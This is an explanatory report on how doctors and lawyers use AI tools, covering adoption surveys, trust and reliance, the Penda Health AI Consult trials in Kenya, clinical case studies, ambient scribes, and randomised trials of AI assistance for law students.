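# AI tools in medical and legal advice: effects on professional judgement, client trust and oversight

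## How are doctors and lawyers using AI in their advice?

Doctors and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to look up evidence, summarise files, record consultations, draft documents and check decisions. Most of the newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to requests. A licensed professional's advice may therefore be partly written by software, often without the patient or client knowing. In the more careful recent surveys, about seven in ten doctors in the United States and about six in ten lawyers in Texas use AI.

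### Why advice depends on trust

Patients have difficulty judging medical care, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in a 1963 article. They cannot test a treatment before receiving it, and few have the same severe illness often enough to learn from experience which doctors are good. The doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both of them know it. Arrow noted strong similarities between the institutions of medicine and law, and his reasoning also applies to legal clients. A client who loses a case can rarely tell whether the lawyer argued it badly or the case was weak. The gap in knowledge varies, and *Why the Economic Aspects of Healthcare are not Unique* points out that a patient may now know more about a particular condition than the doctor does.

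Economists call services such as medical and legal advice credence goods, because buyers struggle to judge their quality even afterwards. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in such markets, experts regularly exploit this to overcharge or defraud consumers. Licensing and professional ethics are meant to limit such abuse. *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026), part of the American Medical Association's ethical code, bases the relationship on trust and requires doctors to be competent and to put the patient's welfare before their own interests. Lawyers owe their clients similar duties of competence and loyalty. Both professions also owe confidentiality, without which patients and clients might withhold embarrassing information, such as a drinking habit or an awkward email.

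AI tools hold no licence and owe nobody a duty. When a doctor relies on one to advise a patient, the patient is trusting the doctor and may never see the tool.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People trust a system when they expect it to help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", and they rely on it when they act on what it produces. A doctor may distrust a note-taking tool but use it because the clinic is running late, or trust it but not have time to switch it on.

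Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See gave examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. People can also trust one function of a system and not another. A lawyer might sensibly trust a tool to summarise a witness statement but not to find case law.

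Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Knowing how often a tool is right does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If a lawyer knows that a research tool answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and accepts all 100 answers, she gets 90 right, perhaps more than she would have alone, but over-relies ten times. A colleague who rejects 20 answers, ten wrong and ten right, accepts no wrong answers but under-relies ten times. To tell these two lawyers apart, a researcher needs to know which answers each accepted and which were correct, and a questionnaire about trust provides neither.

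A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments, across all fields, with an objective measure of appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them tested novices. *Beyond checking*, a 2026 paper on students' use of AI, notes that a single output can be accurate in one place and misleading in another, so a reader may have to accept or reject it claim by claim. The same is true of long documents such as clinical notes and legal briefs.

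### What the tools do

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. It is older than LLMs. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes early systems that worked from fixed rules. They checked prescriptions for drug interactions, helped with doses, or raised an alert when a test result crossed a threshold. When such a system makes an error, an engineer can usually find the rule that caused it.

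An LLM builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, at each step picking a likely continuation of the text so far. This produces readable prose on almost any subject, but false statements read as well as true ones. A hallucination is fluent but invented output, such as a court case that does not exist.

Many professional products try to limit hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection, such as medical journals or court judgments, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. The model then writes an answer that cites them, and the reader can open each source to check the answer. The search may still miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has since overruled, and the model may misstate what a real passage holds. A misstated source is harder to catch than an invented one because the citation leads to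 a real document.

The main kinds of tool differ in what they take in and in who reads the result.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence search | A clinical question | A summary of studies or guidelines, with citations | The doctor |
| Clinical decision support | The patient's record, test results or scans | A warning, risk score or suggested diagnosis | The doctor, sometimes a nurse or pharmacist |
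| Ambient scribe | The sound of the consultation | A draft clinical note | The doctor, then other clinicians and often the patient |
| Message drafting | A patient's or client's message, and parts of the file | A draft reply | The professional, then the sender of the message |
| Legal research | A legal question | An answer citing statutes and cases | The lawyer |
| Document review | Contracts, emails or other evidence | Summaries, extracted clauses, a list of relevant items | The lawyer or a paralegal |
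| Legal drafting | Instructions, facts and model documents | A draft letter, contract or brief | The lawyer, then the client, the opponent or a judge |

### A visit to the doctor

A patient who writes to a clinic about dizzy spells may have asked a chatbot first. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 29% had never had a patient tell them they were using it.

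In a survey of doctors, the most common use of AI was summarising research, reported by 39%, up from 13% in 2024. A doctor might ask for such a summary to check whether a recent change of tablets could explain a patient's dizziness. Before an appointment, AI can draft the clinic's reply to a patient's message (19%) and condense ten years of records into a page (28%). It can also translate when the doctor and patient don't share a language (18%). During the consultation, an ambient scribe can record the conversation and draft the note, and researchers have tested these scribes in clinical trials. Decision support may warn of an interaction between two drugs, and 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. After the appointment, AI may help complete the visit note and billing codes (28%) and write the care plan or instructions the patient takes home (30%).

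An omission in an AI summary of a patient's records can carry over into later notes and summaries. If the summary leaves out that the patient once stopped a drug because it made him faint, the doctor may not ask about it. The AI scribe then has nothing to record, and next year's summary will draw on a note with the same omission. Comparing the new summary with the last note won't reveal the problem, because the information is missing from both.

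### A legal brief

Suppose a sales manager sues her former employer for unpaid commission, and her lawyer has to file a brief, the written argument for the court. An AI tool can summarise the account she gives at their first meeting. The employer then hands over several thousand emails in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and a review tool picks out those that seem relevant. The lawyer puts the legal question to a research tool, uses a drafting tool to write a first version of the argument, and perhaps checks the citations with another program. AI may also write the email that explains the brief to the client.

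LawSites' *Legal industry reaches AI tipping point* gives a rough idea of how common each use was in 2025. Among lawyers who used generative AI, 40% used it for legal research, 25% to draft communications, 23% to summarise legal narratives, 19% to review documents and 11% to review discovery. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* reports higher figures, in a similar order, from a British survey in mid-2026: 69% for research, 62% for summaries, and 53% each for drafting and document review.

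Some errors at these steps are easier to find than others. Invented citations have repeatedly reached the courts, but anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. If the review tool missed the one email in which the employer promised the manager her commission, only someone who reads the emails will know. The opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes in the brief, but it will look for weaknesses in the manager's case, not evidence that would help her. A clinical note seldom gets this kind of scrutiny unless the treatment ends in a lawsuit.

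### How many doctors and lawyers use AI

The best-known figure for doctors comes from an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 US doctors, conducted between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put the share who use AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. However, TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, a trade-press article on the same survey, put it at 72%.

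In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 72% of doctors said they had brought at least one of 17 listed AI uses into their practice, 19% reported none, and 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association added the unsure doctors to the users and reported 81% under the label "any awareness or use". The 2023 figure counts only doctors who named a use, so it is comparable to the 72%. On that basis, use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026.

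Even the corrected trend is approximate, because the list of uses had grown from 15 to 17 and the 2026 results, unlike the earlier ones, include people who did not finish the survey. Only 1,342 of the 1,692 respondents answered the question about uses. If none of the other 350 used AI, the share of the sample using it would be 57%. That is an extreme assumption, and a second survey suggests that the real share is well above 57%. Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals that offers its own AI tools, found that use among the members it surveyed rose from 47% in March and April 2025 to 63% between November 2025 and January 2026. Its respondents came from 15 specialties and do not represent all doctors. Doximity did ask how often they used AI at work, and in the later round 74% of users said they used it at least daily.

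Many of the prominent surveys of lawyers come from companies that sell them software. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) draws on surveys from three such companies, Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am. Vendors' surveys tend to report high AI use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on responses from more than 700 lawyers, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put adoption at 94% among 543 British legal professionals. Both companies sell legal research tools, and lawyers who answer a vendor's AI survey may well be keener on AI than their colleagues.

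Surveys by organisations with nothing to sell report lower AI use. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% of the state's lawyers use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Among those who choose not to, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reported on a national survey of 1,302 people who graduated from US law schools in 2022. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, the same months as Doximity's later round, and found that 48% used AI at work frequently or occasionally, 30% rarely and 22% never. Use in this group is therefore 48% or 78%, depending on whether "rarely" counts, and differences in wording like this probably explain part of the spread between surveys.

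AI use also varies with firm size. Among US firms with 150 or more lawyers, 56% told the ranking company Best Lawyers that they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, compared with 28% of all firms with 20 or more lawyers (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, put AI adoption among sole practitioners and small firms at 14% in 2025 (*In the news*).

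Many lawyers who use AI use general-purpose products. In the State Bar of Texas survey, 63% of AI users named ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and 30% named Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. A survey by 8am, reported in the ABA Journal, found that nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose tools for work and 42% used tools made for legal work. Legal research was the most common use of AI among the Texas lawyers, although ChatGPT does not include a legal database.

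## Does AI assistance improve medical care?

AI assistance improves clinicians' notes and written treatment plans, and it usually raises doctors' scores on test cases. Ambient scribes also save doctors a modest amount of time on their notes. It is still uncertain whether AI assistance makes patients healthier. One of the first trials to follow patients enrolled 9,691 people at clinics in Kenya and found no significant difference in health outcomes over the next two weeks between those treated with and without AI assistance.

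### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to ask. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic record that officers could press to get an LLM's comments on the current visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version of its tool, AI Consult, that checks every visit automatically.

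Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the software works. The officer types into the record as usual. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the software sends everything she has written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also sends instructions that describe the clinic, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of entries that deserve each colour of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

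Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also needed several attempts to set the threshold for a red alert. An early version turned red whenever part of the patient's history was missing, which was reasonable in principle but unworkable in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

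NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but the software displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The software had only picked out the high heart rate in his record, and Njeri still had to examine him to find the murmur.

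### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 records. From March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

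Those percentages are relative to a high error rate. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This implies that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 57%. Errors this common cannot all be dangerous, and they included leaving out advice to the patient. The physicians also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

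The raters saw only the records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study), so part of the improvement may be in the writing and not in the care. Treatment errors fell by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the records, compared with 13% in the original ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because an LLM had already checked the notes in one group. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors.

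The software had little clear effect until Penda also coached officers to use it. In the first weeks, officers left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts but did not show them. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually and sent them scores ranking them against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to rule out chance, and 13% afterwards. A clinic that used the same software without the coaching might get only the smaller reduction.

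Officers with AI Consult also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits where the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's share stayed between 45% and 50%.

Two patients died after the software raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by an officer without the tool. The software was running in the background and raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination, but it did not show them to the officer. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the AI group, for whom red alerts recommended oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, so the officer may never have seen them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

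In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

### The 2026 trial: what happened to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomised clinical officers, each with a cluster of patients, rather than individual patients, because an officer who learned something from an alert could also use it when treating patients without the tool. The trial assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and analysed 9,347.

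The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians who did not know which group the patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the comparison group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI.

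The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. The odds of treatment failure were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with AI and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more failures with AI. When events are rare, the odds are almost the same as the risk, so 1.08 means roughly 8% more failures and 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer.

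The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics with more AI patients also had sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

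| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 10 of 200 (5%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of the AI group's patients come from the clinic where failures are common with or without AI. The same reversal can occur if a few officers who treat many high-risk patients happen to be in the same group. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but such uneven groups are the likely cause. Their estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very imprecise.

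The adjusted result is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. On this evidence, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

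### Better notes, similar outcomes

The officers' notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of them on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI on all three.

Better plans may not change outcomes within 14 days, because many people who visit a primary care clinic have something that will clear up by itself. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. The two Penda studies support this. In the first, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, while in the second only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors that reviewers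 find in a record therefore have no visible effect within two weeks. Some benefits also take years to appear, as when an officer spots high blood pressure today and may prevent a stroke ten years from now.

Patients' behaviour also complicates the measure. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). People often want a prescription. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may return a few days later, still coughing, and that visit can count as a treatment failure.

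The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's text. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they counted. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without, and treatment did not clearly differ for malaria, high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in all, so the study could have missed modest improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but officers may simply have chosen cheaper drugs.

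Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the tool's effect. It started in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have kept what they learned. The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas the largest gains in the 2025 study came after Penda began its coaching and rankings.

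Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median score of 4 out of 5 among the 826 who answered a survey. They never saw the AI's screen and did not know which group their officer was in, so the scores reflect the consultation rather than their feelings about AI. The trial also found no sign of harm, though a trial of this size could have missed a rare one. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the comparison group, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool.

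### What officers did with the red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged about 92% definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%) safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

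That last figure is too high to come only from officers who ignored good advice. Rejected alerts and fully followed alerts could together account for at most 427 of the 716 decisions that the physicians judged unjustified. In at least 289 cases, therefore, the officer must have followed only part of the advice. An officer might, for example, change the prescription but not order the recommended test.

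Officers had reasons for not following every alert. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time. The rest are seldom wrong but do not help much. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that accounted for which drugs were available locally. An officer may also know something about the patient that is not in the record. But the reviewers had 10 to 16 years of clinical experience in Kenya, and they are unlikely to have misjudged most of the 716 cases.

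If the reviewers are right, officers in the trial often did not use the tool's good advice, and more coaching might have produced a larger effect. But following every alert would not be safe. About one in 24 contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians in experiments have followed wrong advice from AI. The review also covered only the alerts that appeared. In 2025, Penda's safety reports included three cases in which the AI failed to suggest a safer option, one of which involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

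### Trials on written cases

Most trials of LLMs with doctors use written cases. Researchers describe a patient, ask doctors for a diagnosis or plan, and grade the answers against a list drawn up by experts. This is far quicker than following patients, and it lets researchers compare the doctors' answers with those the AI gives alone on the same cases, which is difficult to do in a clinic.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. Fifty doctors diagnosed complex cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources and half with the reference sources alone. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Poor prompting and a reluctance to abandon a first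 impression may both help explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored much lower than GPT-4 alone, but the trial tested neither explanation.

The group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do next for a patient rather than on diagnosis. This time GPT-4 helped. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, puts the gain at 6.5 percentage points, with doctors spending about two extra minutes per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, note that these doctors did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone either.

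Both trials gave doctors an ordinary chatbot, whereas Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote detailed instructions to make GPT-4 act more like a colleague. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Among the 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who saw it after giving their own averaged 82%, and those who used only conventional sources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted doctors.

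Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and doctors without AI scored almost the same in both. They conclude that the gain came from the design of the collaboration, not from a better model. This is plausible, but the two trials recruited different doctors at different times. The 75% also came from the first answers of doctors who then got the AI's second opinion, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again.

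GPT-4's second opinions were also less independent than they appeared. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly separate list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. GPT-4 seems to have been influenced by the answers it had just read, so its agreement may repeat the doctor's opinion rather than confirm it. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's second opinion in 52 cases and fell in 12.

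A newer model did not remove the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a randomised study from April 2026. The researchers asked 101 US doctors to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The cases were based on real questions from general doctors to specialists. Experts had rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or harmful. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and avoided the harmful ones, with the most serious errors counting most.

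Doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from the AI, much as the officers at Penda did with their alerts. Those who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the model, because each had included useful recommendations that the other missed.

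The scoring probably favoured AI somewhat. An LLM marked the plans and often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Doctors writing to colleagues leave out what they consider obvious, such as telling a patient to come back if symptoms get worse, whereas chatbots tend to include such details. Wu and colleagues gave doctors and models almost the same instructions to be complete, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

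When used alone, the models made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. By comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

| Trial | Model | Doctors | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
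| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | GPT-4 | 92 | Lower | 6.5 points higher | Not reliably beaten by doctors with AI |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 70 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 101 | Lowest | Higher | Leading models higher still |

Doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in any of these four trials. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled several studies and similarly found that adding a doctor did not always improve on the AI's own performance. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by epocrates, that AI alone will probably outperform doctors using AI at five cognitive tasks in medicine.

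Written cases make AI look more capable than it is, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to write down. At Penda the model received only what the officer typed, and in some of the 2025 safety reports it could not have helped because the crucial detail was never in the record. If Njeri had not measured the baby's heart rate, there would have been no yellow alert. The trials give good reason to think that doctors should use more of AI's suggestions, but they do not test what would happen if nobody examined the patient.

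Simulated consultations are closer to real practice because doctors have to obtain the information themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without, after adjustment. The gain was larger than in either of Goh's trials, although no real patient's health was at stake.

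### Ambient scribes

Ambient scribes have a more modest aim. They take over some of the typing and leave the medical decisions to the doctor, so trials have mostly measured time and burnout. (The patient's consent to being recorded is a separate question.)

A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two AI scribe products with 238 physicians. One reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, which would save ten minutes a day for a doctor who spends five minutes on each of 20 notes. The result for one product cannot be assumed to apply to all of them. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation when they had a scribe.

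In one study, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% before they began using a scribe to 38.8% afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and people often try a new tool when they are most exhausted, so some would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. Those who disliked the scribe may also have been less likely to complete the second survey. The randomised trials make it plausible that scribes bring some relief, but not that they account for the whole 13-point fall.

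Saving time on notes helps only if the notes are accurate. An AI scribe can leave out a symptom, record an examination that never took place, or attribute a relative's illness to the patient. There are few good figures on how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found that LLM assistance improved the overall quality of clinical documentation, but that factual error rates remained at roughly 26–36%. This range covers LLM-assisted documentation in general, so it is not an error rate for ambient scribes or any particular product. Rates also depend on what researchers count, since a wrong date and a wrong drug are both errors but only the wrong drug is likely to hurt the patient.

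Checking the draft also takes time. The 22 minutes saved in Wisconsin comes to about a minute per patient for a doctor who sees 20 patients. If the doctor spent one more minute per patient comparing the draft with what was said, that would use up almost all of the saving.

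## Does AI assistance improve legal work?

AI assistance helps law students work faster, and tools from late 2024 also improved much of their writing, but AI assistance did not reliably make their work more accurate. Nearly all the controlled experiments tested students, and none measured outcomes for clients. Legal research tools that search case law before answering hallucinate less than ordinary chatbots, but they still give wrong answers and cite real cases for claims those cases don't support.

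### The first trial: faster but barely better

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of an LLM as an aid to legal work. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 60 law students at the University of Minnesota to draft a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. They chose at random which students could use GPT-4. Students trained with it for several hours beforehand, and the graders did not know who had used it.

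GPT-4 cut the time spent on the complaint by 24%, the contract by 32%, the handbook by 21% and the memo by 12%. Quality changed little. On a scale with a maximum of 4.0, grades rose by 0.17 for the complaint, 0.24 for the contract and 0.07 for the handbook, and fell by 0.07 for the memo. Even the contract's gain was smaller than the difference between a B and a B+ in American grading, which is about 0.3.

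On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, weaker students gained more than strong ones, while fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time. Students also guessed correctly which tasks it had helped with. Choi and colleagues considered their results almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI could improve lawyers' efficiency, because the tools would get better and lawyers would gain practice with them. A fund at the University of Minnesota Law School paid for the research.

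### The second trial: better writing, uncertain accuracy

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the three researchers, then led a larger trial with newer tools, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 127 upper-level students at the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. In October 2024 each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, was a RAG tool that fetched legal sources for GPT-4o and supplied ready-made prompts.

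According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024) in the AEA RCT Registry, law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used. Overall quality was the average of the five scores.

Each tool raised overall quality on four of the six assignments. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), a report on the preprint, the gains on those assignments were 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists which assignments improved:

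| Assignment | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Better |
| Legal memo for a partner | Better | Better |
| Written analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter about a non-compete clause | Better | No clear gain |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The non-disclosure agreement was the only contract in the set, and one agreement is too little evidence to settle whether AI helps with contracts as well as litigation. In the first trial, by contrast, GPT-4 improved marks most on the contract task.

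Three of the five criteria concern presentation, and most of the improvement came in those three. Students' legal analysis also improved with o1-preview on three assignments. But accuracy rose with o1-preview only when students analysed a single document that the researchers gave them, and it fell with Vincent AI on one assignment. A letter could therefore earn a better overall mark even though the law in it was no more reliable. A client would probably notice the clearer writing but not a mistake about a filing deadline.

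Graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI. If every student finished every assignment, each count covers 254 pieces of work. The difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful, and even the difference between 11 and 4 could be due to chance. The four errors in the unaided work show that people also misstate sources.

The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. The 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave separate ranges for the two tools: 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The researchers defined productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so a gain of 130% does not mean that students completed more than twice as much work. The time savings in the preprint were much smaller, at 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% with o1-preview.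 The largest saving, 37%, would let a student finish about 59% more assignments in the same number of hours.

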